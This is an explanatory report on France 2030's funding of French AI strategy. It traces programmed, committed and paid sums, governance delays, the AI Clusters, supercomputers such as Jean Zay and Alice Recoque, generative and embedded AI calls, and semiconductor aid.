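# France 2030 and its funding of French AI strategy

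## How France 2030 works and how much of it goes to AI

France 2030 is a French state investment plan that funds research, new technology and industrial production. President Emmanuel Macron announced it on 12 October 2021. Its budget is €54 billion, about €34 billion of it new money. The rest came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), an earlier series of state investment programmes that France 2030 absorbed. The plan paid for the whole second phase of France's national AI strategy, which ran mostly from 2023 to 2025. The government has said that much of the money for the third phase, which began in February 2025, also comes from France 2030.

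The plan aims to transform key sectors of the economy, including energy, hydrogen, cars, aircraft and space. About €40.5 billion goes to "directed" innovation, where the state chooses the sector or technology. The other €13.5 billion supports research, training and innovation in general. For directed innovation, the government drew up about twenty "acceleration strategies", each of which combines funding for one field with work on standards, research and training. One of these is the second phase of the AI strategy. The fullest public account of its spending is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court (below, "the Court").

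French accounts describe this money as programmed when the state sets it aside in the budget, committed when the state legally promises it to a project, and paid when the project receives it. By December 2026, the government had committed €42.5 billion of the €54 billion to some 9,300 projects, according to info.gouv.fr's *France 2030 célèbre ses 5 ans à L'Elysée*. That included €17 billion for industry, €14 billion for public research and €7.5 billion for digital technology. The government says it still has €10 billion to commit, although subtraction gives €11.5 billion, and it lists AI among its priorities for that money.

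### The first phase, 2018–2022

France's AI strategy predates France 2030. Macron launched it in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on the subject. To move quickly without creating new instruments, the government drew on existing ones: ministries' own budgets, the second and third PIA programmes, an innovation fund, a fund for modernising public administration and a training plan. The Court estimates that the state programmed €1,527 million and committed €1,272 million. Of the commitments, €588 million went to research and €366 million to defence and security. A €128 million budget line for higher education outside the doctorate never received any money. These figures are approximate because the departments in charge had kept no rigorous record and had great difficulty reconstructing one for the auditors.

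Funding the second phase from France 2030 alone made the accounts easier to follow. Since 2024 the plan's managers have also had better tracking tools, and they send Parliament a quarterly financial report. But the auditors found in 2025 that the bodies involved still had trouble reconciling their data.

### From committee to payment

The secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), an office under the Prime Minister, runs France 2030 and signs its investment decisions. The national AI coordinator steers the AI strategy across ministries. The coordinator works inside the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the Economy Ministry's enterprise directorate, which also coordinates the plan's strategies for cloud computing and 5G. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, has coordinated the research side of the AI strategy since 2019 and the higher education side since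 April 2024. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which funds research, and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, handle most of the money on the state's behalf.

An AI project passes through these bodies roughly as follows, on the Court's description.

1. The coordinator's two committees examine it. Both meet monthly with the coordinator in the chair. The steering committee includes people from neighbouring fields, such as the coordinators for electronics, cloud computing and digital health. The strategic committee prepares the administrations' positions for the next stage.
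2. A ministerial committee for digital affairs, also monthly, considers the project. This committee governs everything digital in France 2030.
3. Once the project has approval, the SGPI signs a formal investment decision. If the decision exceeds €15 million, the executive committee of France 2030, which brings together the heads of the government departments concerned, must approve it, and the Prime Minister must then agree. This extra step takes several months.
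4. The operator runs a call for projects, selects winners and signs contracts with them. The ANR convenes an international jury and proposes a list of winners to the Prime Minister. Bpifrance follows similar steps but uses no outside experts or juries.
5. The operator pays the money and monitors the contract. At the ANR, a panel of independent experts also reviews results while the programme is running.

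The stages overlap, since the ANR's list of winners itself goes back up to the Prime Minister before anyone signs a contract.

Most of the second phase's schemes started one to three years after the government first announced them. The Court blames the plan's complicated governance and a habit of waiting for ministers to confirm decisions at annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. It accepts that part of the delay had a purpose, because officials sent applications back several times for improvement.

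The €15 million threshold cannot be the whole explanation. P16, a programme to develop open-source machine learning software, had a budget of only €7.9 million, yet its first commitment came in February 2024, more than two years after its announcement in November 2021. The AI share of Compétences et métiers d'avenir, a training scheme, was worth €200 million, and its first commitment came within about six months. That scheme covered every kind of "job of the future" and did not depend on a new instrument for AI, which may be why it started faster. By mid-2025, however, the state had committed less than half of the scheme's AI money.

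The coordinator's post has been a weak point. The government moved it from the Prime Minister's digital directorate to the Economy Ministry in March 2020, and its holder has only ever had a team of essentially one deputy. Guillaume Avrin, a roboticist who had run AI work at the national metrology and testing laboratory, became coordinator in January 2023 (info.gouv.fr, 2023). According to two senators, Michallet and Garnier (2026), in *L'entreprise 5.0*, he left in July 2025 and his successor arrived in March 2026. They found it surprising that nobody had steered a national priority in the meantime. ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator* gives June as his last month, which would make the gap slightly longer.

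The office was already short of staff. In April 2025 the Direction générale des entreprises' *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) advertised the deputy coordinator's post as vacant, with applications open until the end of May. The vacancy came as the third phase was taking shape. It affected the stage where ministries work out together what to fund, because the coordinator chairs both committees at the start of the chain.

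In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government in July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin seems to credit this finding to the Court. But the Court's report dates from November 2025, four months before the vacancy ended, and the wording matches the senators' report much more closely. Valentin also asked which strategic decisions the government had delayed or failed to take during those eight months. That is worth asking because neither the senators nor the Court names a particular project that the vacancy held up.

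### The second-phase budget

The government announced the second phase in November 2021 with a budget of €2.1 billion, of which the state would pay €1.5 billion. It had made no overall assessment of the first phase. The second phase had three aims: higher education and research in AI, the spread of AI through the economy, and "embedded, frugal and trustworthy" AI. Embedded AI runs inside a device, such as a car or an industrial machine, instead of in a data centre.

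The government revised the AI budget in 2023, when pressure on public finances led it to move money around within France 2030. The success of ChatGPT had also shown that France depended almost entirely on foreign technology for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and the 2021 plan had made no provision for it. The government therefore made generative AI a fourth priority. It stopped some schemes that it judged unconvincing and cut others, including the AI Clusters, the university-led research and teaching centres that form the strategy's largest item. The programmed total came to €1,055 million, 30% below the announced amount. If the original plan included no money for generative AI, funding for the three original aims fell by closer to 40%.

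The final budget broke down like this, in the Court's figures:

| Priority | Programmed (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education and research | 687.9 | 65% |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | 21% |
| Generative AI and computing power | 136.2 | 13% |
| Adoption of AI by businesses | 10.0 | 1% |
| Total | 1,055.2 | 100% |

The last priority's small share is odd because officials had come to regard the spread of AI through the economy as the guiding purpose of the whole phase. The 1% covers help for ordinary businesses that want to use AI. It understates what companies received, since firms that develop AI could also win money under the embedded and generative headings. When Michallet and Garnier questioned the balance in 2026, the ministry responsible for AI replied that spending two thirds of the money on research and higher education had been indispensable to lay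 the foundations, but that direct support for companies now had to come first.

The government set its targets for the AI strategy late, and they match the funding poorly. In 2024 it chose a handful of indicators for 2025 and 2030. One was the number of people with an AI diploma or certificate from schemes the strategy funds, which was to rise from 50,000 to 400,000. Another was the share of companies with more than ten staff that use an AI system specific to their needs, which was to rise from 7% to 20% on a programmed budget of €10 million. Officials update the indicators once a year, which is too seldom for day-to-day management, and the coordinator relied more on advice from senior experts.

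### How much the state had paid by mid-2025

By 30 June 2025, the state had programmed €1,055 million for the second phase, committed €830 million (79% of the programmed budget) and paid €289 million. The Court highlights 35% as the rate at which the state was using the money, which is payments as a share of commitments. Its summary prints this figure next to the programmed total of €1.1 billion, so it is easy to misread as a share of that total. Payments were 27% of the programmed budget.

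The payment rate was low partly because officials were slow to sign contracts and partly because they signed long contracts that the state pays in instalments. The AI Clusters accounted for more than half of the money the state had committed but not yet paid across the whole phase. The state had committed all €360 million of their funding but paid only €61 million, leaving about €299 million outstanding, because the first commitments dated from late 2024 and the contracts last five years. Without the AI Clusters, payments come to about 48% of commitments.

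The state had also paid out a smaller share of its commitments in higher education and research, with €136 million paid of €525 million committed, or 26%. For the three other priorities together, it had paid about €153 million of €305 million (by subtraction), or half. Payments were slow across the AI strategy, but the overall share of 35% is due in good part to one late decision on a large, long-running programme.

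These figures are well over a year old, and payments on the five-year contracts will have continued since. The December 2026 total of €42.5 billion cannot be used to update them because it covers commitments across all of France 2030.

### Totals that are easy to confuse

Politicians and journalists quote several very different sums for French AI spending. The main ones are these:

| Total | What it covers | Whose money |
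|---|---|---|
| €1.1 billion | Second phase of the AI strategy, as programmed | The state, through France 2030 |
| €2.4 billion | First and second phases together | The state, from several budgets |
| €3.4 billion | All AI-related commitments in France 2030 up to the end of 2024 | The state, through France 2030 |
| €10 billion | Bpifrance's planned support for AI by 2029 | The public investment bank |
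| €109 billion | Investment in France that Macron announced in February 2025 | Mainly private investors |

Michallet and Garnier put the cost of the strategy so far at €2.4 billion, adding €1.3 billion for the first phase to €1.1 billion for the second. Both numbers are rounded up, and the unrounded sum is closer to €2.3 billion. More importantly, the total combines money committed in the first phase with money programmed for the second. Commitments alone came to about €2.1 billion across the two phases by mid-2025. Most of the first-phase money also came from outside France 2030, so the total does not show how much the plan itself has spent.

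ActuIA credits Avrin with mobilising over €1.5 billion of public investment, which is close to what the government first promised in 2021 for the second phase but well above what it programmed.

The €3.4 billion has a wider scope. It comes from "Convergence IA", an exercise in which the SGPI and the coordinator try to connect the AI strategy with the rest of France 2030. Many of the plan's other digital programmes include AI. For instance, the call for embedded AI projects was a joint effort with the electronics strategy. The SGPI also invests in things AI depends on, such as cloud services, data storage, electronics and nuclear power. At least €2.5 billion of the €3.4 billion must be outside the second-phase budget, since commitments under that budget had reached only €830 million six months later. How much of that amount counts as AI spending depends on the definition used, and the Court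 treats the €3.4 billion as an estimate.

The share of France 2030 that goes to AI therefore depends on what is counted. The dedicated second-phase budget is about 2% of the plan's €54 billion. The broad count, which stops at the end of 2024, gives just over 6%. Later money will raise both shares. In June 2026 the Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a further €655 million for AI under the plan, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). However, Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no clear trace of this money in the 2027 budget bill.

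Bpifrance's €10 billion is a target for the bank's own activity over several years. It should not be added to the plan's budget, even though the bank is also one of the plan's operators.

The €109 billion that Macron announced at the AI summit in Paris consists mainly of private investors' plans, above all for data centres. It is about a hundred times the state's second-phase budget. Valentin quotes it alongside the €655 million, as the government's own publicity tends to encourage. Progress on the €109 billion is also harder to measure. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told senators in April 2026 that 75% of the projects were secure, but that this did not mean 75% of the €109 billion. She instead gave their size in electrical power, a little under 5.8 gigawatts.

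## Research centres and training

Six schemes share the €688 million that the state programmed for research and higher education in the second phase, and the three largest account for more than 90% of it. The Cour des comptes gives these figures for 30 June 2025, in millions of euros:

| Scheme | What it pays for | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clusters | Nine university-led centres | 360.0 | 360.0 | 61.2 |
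| Compétences et métiers d'avenir | Training courses | 200.0 | 89.0 | 43.7 |
| PEPR IA | Basic research | 73.0 | 61.5 | 25.0 |
| AI chairs | Research chairs tied to permanent posts | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| P16 | Open-source software | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Maturation and pre-maturation | New companies based on research | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | | 687.9 | 525.4 | 136.3 |

### From the 3IA institutes to the AI Clusters

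The AI Clusters build on a scheme from the first phase. In April 2019 an international jury chose four "3IA" institutes (interdisciplinary institutes for artificial intelligence), in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Together they had 150 research chairs. Inria estimates that over four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year.

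The Court found two main faults with the scheme. The jury had looked at the projects more than at the strength of the institutions behind them, which left out a university as large as Paris-Saclay. The funding also lasted only four years, less than for similar centres in Germany. Meanwhile, Paris-Saclay, Sorbonne University and a partnership between the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC built up AI centres without the 3IA label, helped by state money for individual chairs.

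The AI Clusters call, which opened in June 2023, put all these centres in one competition. *France 2030* (2023), a French government press release, announced €500 million for five to ten centres. The aims were to place at least three French institutions among the world's top 50 universities for AI and to double the number of highly trained specialists.

Only higher education and research institutions could receive the money, though companies could join as partners. According to the ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides des projets financés* (2023), France 2030 would pay at most half of a project's cost, excluding overheads, and private co-funding had to cover at least 20% of the total cost.

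The ANR's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*, its record of the selection, describes two tracks. The four 3IA institutes went straight to full bids. Everyone else first sent a letter of intent, and eight of these candidates went on to submit full bids, which made twelve in all. The jury had 16 members. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the defence company Helsing. Several members worked for French companies or universities, and the ANR barred anyone with a conflict of interest from seeing or discussing the bid concerned. Three members wrote separate reports on each bid, and the jury then sent the team eight questions and heard it for 75 minutes. It rejected three bids and recommended these nine:

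| Cluster | Host | Speciality | Award (€ million) | Former 3IA institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL) | Health, society, digital humanities | 75 | Yes |
| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | Systems, energy, industry | 70 | Yes |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris | Economics, management, engineering | 70 | No |
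| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne University | Law, society and ethics, biosciences and health | 35 | No |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | Human–AI interaction, materials, health | 30 | No |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | Physics, health (cancer) | 20 | No |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | Aircraft, transport | 20 | Yes |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, earth observation, environment | 20 | Yes |
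| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | Cybersecurity, environment | 20 | No |

The four clusters in the Paris region won €200 million, more than half of the total. Lyon submitted its own bid but did not get a cluster. The Côte d'Azur institute was awarded €20 million, only slightly more than the €19 million it had received for 2019 to 2023.

The clusters are spending the money mainly on chairs, doctoral students and new courses. ANITI, for example, planned 19 new chairs and an international master's degree. ENACT planned 18 chairs and aimed for 150 doctoral students in AI by 2030, more than double its starting number. Some of the other promises are hard to believe. News Tank Éducation & Recherche's *IA Cluster* (2024) reports that Hi! PARIS intended to help create 100 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) by 2030. In 2025 the Court counted 16 unicorns in all of France that used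 AI in their products or services.

### What companies contribute

The Court regards private co-funding as one of the scheme's successes. It finds that companies pledged far more than the minimum overall, and takes this as evidence of real demand. The minimum is a share of a project's total cost, so no cluster's figure can exceed 100% if it is calculated the same way. But the Court's figures, which draw on ANR data, range from 20% for ANITI to 48% for ENACT, with two more at 220% for DATAIA and 222% for the Côte d'Azur.

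The two outliers must have a different base, most likely the state's grant. If so, companies would bring about €44 million to each of these clusters. That is at least plausible for the Côte d'Azur, where companies forecast €75 million over seven years, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024). Spread evenly, that is about €54 million over five years.

The percentages for the nine clusters are probably not all based on the grant, though. When the results came out, News Tank Éducation & Recherche reported that industry had pledged more than €32 million to PostGenAI@Paris, against a grant of €35 million. That is over 90% of the grant, yet the Court lists 42%, which would fit a total project cost of about €76 million. Unless the partners later cut their pledges by half, the list seems to mix two measures and cannot be used to rank the clusters.

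The pledges are also not all cash. The ANR's guidance to bidders, *Appel à projets IA Cluster* (2023), accepted staff time and equipment as well as money. It suggested valuing each doctoral student employed by a company under the state's industrial PhD scheme at €200,000. Companies typically made written commitments for three or four years, and bidders could extend these "reasonably" over the seven years then planned. Foreign companies counted the same as French ones, and the co-funders include Facebook France at PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and Huawei at MIAI. The pledges show that companies were interested, but how much the clusters will receive is less certain.

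### Three years from announcement to first commitment

The government announced the clusters in November 2021 and first committed money to them in November 2024. The ANR's calendar suggests that repeated quality checks on the applications, the government's main justification, explain only a small part of the delay:

- About 19 months passed before the call opened, on 15 June 2023.
- Candidates then had between three and five months to write full bids, which were due on 28 September for the 3IA institutes and 9 November for the others.
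- The evaluation ended on 23 April 2024, about seven months after the first bids came in.
- Macron announced the winners on 21 May, but the Prime Minister did not sign the decision until 4 November, more than six months after the final recommendations.

According to these dates, the state made its first commitments about a year after candidates submitted their bids. The Court reports a gap of two years, which is hard to reconcile with a call that opened in June 2023.

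In March 2024, when the jury had nearly finished, the state asked for an extra round of evaluation because it had cut the budget to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. The original budget was €500 million according to the ANR and the government's press release, but €450 million according to the Court, so the cut was either 28% or 20%.

Annual funding hardly changed, going from about €71 million (€500 million over seven years) to €72 million (€360 million over five). The annual amount rose if the Court's lower starting figure is used. MIAI had asked for nearly €100 million and received €70 million, which is about €14 million a year in both cases. The clusters mainly lost years of funding, but the Court had already criticised the 3IA institutes' funding as too short-term. It also found that the renegotiation disrupted the selection and made the projects narrower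 and less ambitious. Diana Sebbar, executive director of the Côte d'Azur institute, told AEF info that the institute would have to rework its plans to fit the new budget.

The 3IA institutes' original funding was due to run out before the new contracts started, so the state gave them bridging money to continue their work.

### How many people the clusters should train

The clusters' main target is the number of people they train each year, which should rise from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 in 2030:

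| Level | 2023 | 2030 target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 9,000 | 34,000 | × 3.8 |
| Master's | 21,000 | 45,000 | × 2.1 |
| Doctorate | 2,200 | 3,600 | × 1.6 |
| Continuing education | 7,000 | 19,000 | × 2.7 |
| Total | 39,200 | 101,600 | × 2.6 |

Master's and doctoral numbers together would roughly double, in line with the government's original aim for highly trained specialists. But growth is fastest at bachelor's level, where courses need many teaching hours and the clusters start from a low base.

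The target year fits the original seven-year plan better than the shorter five-year one. Contracts that began in late 2024 will end in late 2029, so the clusters would need other funding for courses in the target year.

The ANR planned to measure the first results in 2026. It was unclear in 2025 how the agency would share this work with Inria, which steers the scheme. The Court cited Inria's role in monitoring the clusters as an example of a wider problem with sharing tasks and information.

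### Compétences et métiers d'avenir

The second-largest scheme, Compétences et métiers d'avenir ("skills and jobs of the future"), also pays for training. It has a budget of €2 billion across all fields, a tenth of it for AI. The 3IA institutes run four of the AI projects under a shared name, the École française de l'intelligence artificielle. The one in Grenoble doubled the number of students taking AI courses there, according to AEF info.

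France 2030's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de nos quotidiens* (February 2025) reported that €87 million had been awarded so far to 14 projects, which were to offer 400,000 training places by 2030. That is about €220 of state money per place, far too little for a degree course. The Court's figures help explain the low amount. The target is 120,000 people trained by 2028 and another 245,000 "made aware" of AI, so two thirds of the people reached would get only an introduction. The Court adds that most of the projects are for AI specialists, but that the totals do not separate specialists from people in other fields who learn how AI affects their work.

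The Court sees a high risk that the scheme will scatter money over many small projects without changing how institutions teach. As part of the scheme, the state funded studies to find out which industries lacked which skills, and they found a large need for AI training almost everywhere. The Court concludes that the state should train many more people across the whole economy instead of targeting sectors or regions more precisely.

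### Research programmes and software

PEPR IA ("priority research programme and equipment" for AI) is a €73 million programme that Inria runs with the CNRS, France's largest public research body, and the CEA, the atomic and alternative energy commission. Its nine projects bring together more than 50 teams working on AI that uses less energy or runs inside devices, on trustworthy and distributed AI, and on the mathematics behind AI. The first commitment came in October 2023, nearly two years after the announcement. By the time of the Court's report, the programme had involved 150 researchers and recruited 150 doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two thirds of them at leading venues. That is a respectable start for such a young programme, though the number of papers is little indication of whether the research will lead to the breakthroughs it is meant to encourage.

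The programme's subjects reflect the time when officials and researchers chose them, from late 2021. Embedded and low-energy AI looked like a niche in which the CEA and French industry had an advantage. The organisers consulted researchers widely, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. This is surprising because the expertise was available in France, where an open research project was training Bloom, a large language model, on the public supercomputer Jean Zay between May 2021 and May 2022. The AI Clusters have since filled part of the gap, because their call for proposals came after ChatGPT's release. Hi! PARIS, PostGenAI@Paris, MIAI and ENACT all include generative AI or large language models in their plans.

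The much smaller P16 mainly supports scikit-learn, a free toolkit for machine learning that the Court describes as the most widely used in the world. A start-up, Probabl, is developing ways to earn money from the software and bring it into industry while keeping control of it in France. Inria hopes to repeat the model in other fields where France has strong open-source software, such as robotics.

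A further €7 million helps researchers turn their work into companies through regional technology transfer offices. The Court notes a contradiction between this scheme, which tries to speed up the usual steps from laboratory to market, and other parts of the strategy, which assume that those steps suit AI badly.

### Temporary money and permanent posts

Universities need permanent lecturers to keep a new degree running, but the ANR's financial rules don't allow the clusters' grants to cover the basic salaries of permanent public staff. Universities therefore spend the money largely on temporary contracts and teaching paid by the hour. The Court argues that competitive calls for projects are the wrong tool for building courses that last. Universities could move existing permanent posts into AI, but only if they are large enough and keep the same priorities for years. They also have to compete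 with companies that pay AI specialists much more.

Before the clusters were created, centres that did similar work had different statuses, and in April 2023 the Court asked the government to clarify their roles. All nine clusters now have the same label, each is led by a university, and their fields of application are clearer. The Court considers this structure more durable. That seems right for how the centres are organised, but the common label does not give them more permanent staff.

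In May 2024 the government announced a €40 million scheme for AI chairs, also known as AI Faculty France, to address the staffing problem. The scheme would fund chairs only at institutions that created permanent posts. By mid-2025 the state had not chosen an operator for it or committed any money to it. The government moved the scheme to the third phase of the AI strategy, as part of Choose France for Science, a plan announced in April 2025 to attract researchers.

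## Computing power, generative AI, chips and business adoption

The other €367 million of the second-phase budget pays for computing power, generative AI, AI that runs inside devices, and help for ordinary businesses. The Cour des comptes gives these figures for 30 June 2025, in millions of euros:

| Scheme | What it pays for | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commons | Open generative models, data and tools | 58.0 | 58.0 | 9.0 |
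| Jean Zay extension | Supercomputer capacity | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Generative AI uses | Partnerships between suppliers and users | 27.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer network | Support for users of Jean Zay | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| ALT-EDIC | European centre for language AI | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Embedded AI call | AI components for devices | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | Advanced chips | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
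| Evaluation and security of models | Includes the institute INESIA | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge AI test facility | Chip prototypes | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| DIAT | Low-energy AI for local authorities | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepGreen | Open-source platform for embedded AI | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Sector test facilities | Testing in health, farming, cities and industry | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| IA Booster | Advice for businesses | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
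| Total | | 367.2 | 304.2 | 153.0 |

The Jean Zay extension and the microelectronics project account for €90 million of the €153 million paid. Payments equal half of commitments overall, but only 30% when these two projects are excluded, so most of these schemes were paying out almost as slowly as the research ones.

### Jean Zay

Jean Zay is a public supercomputer that the CNRS runs on the Saclay plateau, south of Paris. France 2030 spent €40 million on extending it, and GENCI, the public company that provides supercomputers for French research, added €5 million. The extension raised Jean Zay's capacity from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). According to GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025, the new part contains 1,456 Nvidia H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) of the kind companies use to train large AI models.

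The government announced the extension of Jean Zay in June 2023 and committed the money that December, which was quick by the standards of the strategy. By mid-2025 the state had paid nearly all of it. The process was probably fast because this was a purchase. The machine, the site and the public buyer already existed, and no competition between projects was needed. The €10 million for engineers who help researchers use Jean Zay moved more slowly, since salaries fall due over several years. The authorities also took a long time to secure the team's future, which made the staff harder to manage.

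Academic researchers and companies can both apply for research time on Jean Zay, and scientific experts review the applications. Commercial services have to run elsewhere. Requena (2025), in *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale*, describes a start-up working on breast cancer that does its research on GENCI's machines but uses Scaleway, a French cloud company, to run its finished models for customers.

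The Court estimates demand for the extended machine at more than five times the supply, and GENCI's report puts it at nearly five times. Both figures are based on requests, and applicants who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more, so the real shortage may be smaller. Other evidence still points to growth. AI accounted for 76% of the GPU hours researchers used on GENCI's machines in 2025, and nearly 60% of the AI projects submitted that year were new.

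France 2030 paid for equipment for the Jean Zay supercomputer but not for running it. The CNRS alone pays for the electricity, which the Court put at about €3.4 million for 2025. The site recovers enough heat to warm the equivalent of 1,500 homes. The oldest parts of the machine date from 2019 and need replacing soon, but GENCI's report describes a "highly uncertain budgetary context".

### Alice Recoque

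The next big public machine is Alice Recoque, an "exascale" computer, one that can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. On paper, that is about eight times the capacity of Jean Zay. EuroHPC, through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers together, signed the purchase contract in November 2025 with Eviden, then part of the French IT group Atos.

EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) gives a price of €354.8 million for the supercomputer, its installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, and France, the Netherlands and Greece share the rest. GENCI puts the cost of the whole project at €554 million over five years. The extra €199 million presumably covers running costs. France's contribution comes from France 2030's cloud strategy, so it does not appear in the AI budget.

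EuroHPC and the three countries will divide the machine's computing time in proportion to what they invested, which leaves France with less than half. Some of that time will go to work other than AI, such as climate and medical simulations.

In 2025, the Court expected the Alice Recoque supercomputer to be built by the end of 2026, but it is late. In March 2026, GENCI's *Alice Recoque* (2026) gave a date of the end of 2027. A conference abstract from June, *Alice Recoque, shaping (post) Exascale services in Europe* (2026), still put deployment at the end of 2026, but that may refer only to the start of installation. The most recent source, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), said in November that the machine would arrive in 2027.

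In March 2026 the state nationalised the Atos supercomputer business, which is building Alice Recoque and now trades as Bull. Leroy (2026), in *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain*, reports from its factory in Angers, which has to produce 94 racks for the machine. Leroy values the contract at €365 million, about €10 million more than EuroHPC does.

Alice Recoque will replace Joliot-Curie, a much smaller machine near Paris, according to its host, the CEA. Jean Zay will therefore still be needed. In March 2025 EuroHPC also chose AI Factory France, a project led by GENCI and Inria, to help companies and researchers use public computing power. The project's partners include all nine AI Clusters.

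A French company is building the Alice Recoque supercomputer, but most of its AI work will run on GPUs from AMD, an American firm. A smaller section will use processors from SiPearl, a European designer. Separate France 2030 programmes aim to reduce this dependence on foreign chips.

### The turn to generative AI

According to the Court, only one French organisation was working on models like those behind ChatGPT at the start of 2023. The government responded in June 2023 with a call for "digital commons", resources that anyone may use, such as open models, datasets and software tools. Bpifrance, which runs the call, made its first commitments in June 2024. By mid-2025 it had committed the full €58 million and paid out €9 million.

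One of the winners was OpenLLM-France, a consortium led by the software company Linagora. It trained an open language model called Lucie on Jean Zay, so it drew on two of the strategy's investments. Linagora opened a chatbot based on Lucie to the public in January 2025 but took it offline within days, after users mocked its wrong answers. The company said it had released the chatbot too early and that Lucie was a research project. The model remained available to download, which was the aim of the call.

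The Court considers the turn to generative AI a success. About ten French companies had emerged in the field by 2025, working on text, images, video, voice and software agents. The Court credits the call with helping new companies raise money and encouraging some to release open models, especially for images. It also notes that the national AI coordinator met many founders before they set up their companies or decided to do so in France.

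The timing makes it hard to credit the call with much of this progress. The Court says that France made it "in a few months", yet no money was committed until mid-2024. French AI start-ups of all kinds raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, over 200 times what the call had paid by mid-2025. Winning public support may still have reassured investors, and the coordinator's meetings may have helped even though they cost almost nothing. But the Court does not compare the winners with companies that applied and lost, which would be the obvious way to check.

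A second call, worth €27 million, was for projects that bring suppliers of generative AI together with organisations that want to use it. The government announced it in April 2024 but chose the winners only in summer 2025, a long delay in a field where models become outdated within months. The June figures therefore do not include the winning projects.

The smallest item is €1.2 million for ALT-EDIC, an alliance of 25 EU countries that France started to develop AI for European languages. It has €88 million in European funding and is based in Villers-Cotterêts, north-east of Paris. So far it has started a dialogue between owners of cultural data and developers who want to train models on it without infringing copyright.

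### Embedded AI

The government planned from the beginning to support embedded AI, because French carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and other industrial companies need it. The main instrument is a €66 million call for projects that develop and demonstrate AI components for devices. Bpifrance made the first commitments in May 2023 and had paid out €18 million two years later.

The AI strategy also included €50 million for a joint European project on microelectronics and connectivity. It is an "important project of common European interest", a status that lets several EU governments jointly give companies more aid than the normal rules allow. France selected 12 projects under it. The Court records the whole €50 million as paid, probably because it was a single contribution to a scheme managed under the electronics strategy.

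Three smaller schemes support the same field or try to reduce the energy that AI uses:

- PREVAIL, a European test facility with €25 million from the strategy, develops prototypes of new chips.
- DeepGreen, led by the CEA, is an open-source platform for putting AI on small devices. The Court says that its real impact is still to be determined.
- DIAT pays about a dozen local authorities to try out AI that needs little energy or data, as part of their environmental plans.

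Large companies are quickly finding uses for embedded AI, but the French firms that make the hardware have trouble standing out from foreign competitors and raising money. The Court calls their situation fragile, even though it ranks several of them among the best placed in Europe. If these difficulties continue, French industry may adopt embedded AI mainly by buying foreign chips, contrary to the programme's aim.

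France 2030 is also funding longer-term research on AI chips. Inria and the CEA lead the CAMELIA programme, which began in early 2026 and will run for about six years with more than 20 research teams. According to GENCI, the programme aims to develop faster and more energy-efficient AI processors, along with the software they need.

### Aid for the semiconductor industry

France 2030's electronics strategy provides much more money for chips. When Macron presented it in July 2022, the government promised more than €5 billion in public support, about five times the budget for the second phase of the AI strategy. Most of this should not be counted as AI spending, because the strategy supports chips of every kind. French manufacturers mainly make chips for cars, industrial equipment and connected devices, and they do not produce the advanced processors used to train large models.

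The biggest project was a new factory at Crolles, near Grenoble, which the Franco-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics planned with the American company GlobalFoundries. In 2023 the government put its aid at €2.9 billion, out of a total cost of about €7.5 billion. At a 2025 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, STMicroelectronics said the two companies had made the decision in late 2021 and early 2022 in response to market demand, which it described as indispensable for any industrial investment.

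The Cour des comptes' *Le soutien à la filière des semi-conducteurs* (April 2026) is the first complete overview of public aid to the whole semiconductor industry between 2018 and 2025. The auditors interviewed officials and companies about 60 times, and a data scientist helped them trace all the payments. In the subtitle, the Court calls for turning France's scientific strengths into "levers of sovereignty".

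A 2026 review of the sector by the finance ministry's inspectorate, the IGF, found that France and Europe depend on foreign suppliers at both ends of the supply chain. The IGF recommended that the state choose which parts of the industry to support based on their likely growth and whether French companies can realistically enter them. It also recommended preserving certain skills, making it easier for young companies to qualify for aid, and coordinating with other European countries to avoid outbidding each other with subsidies. The advice to be selective is sensible for a country of France's size, since even €5 billion may not pay for a single factory.

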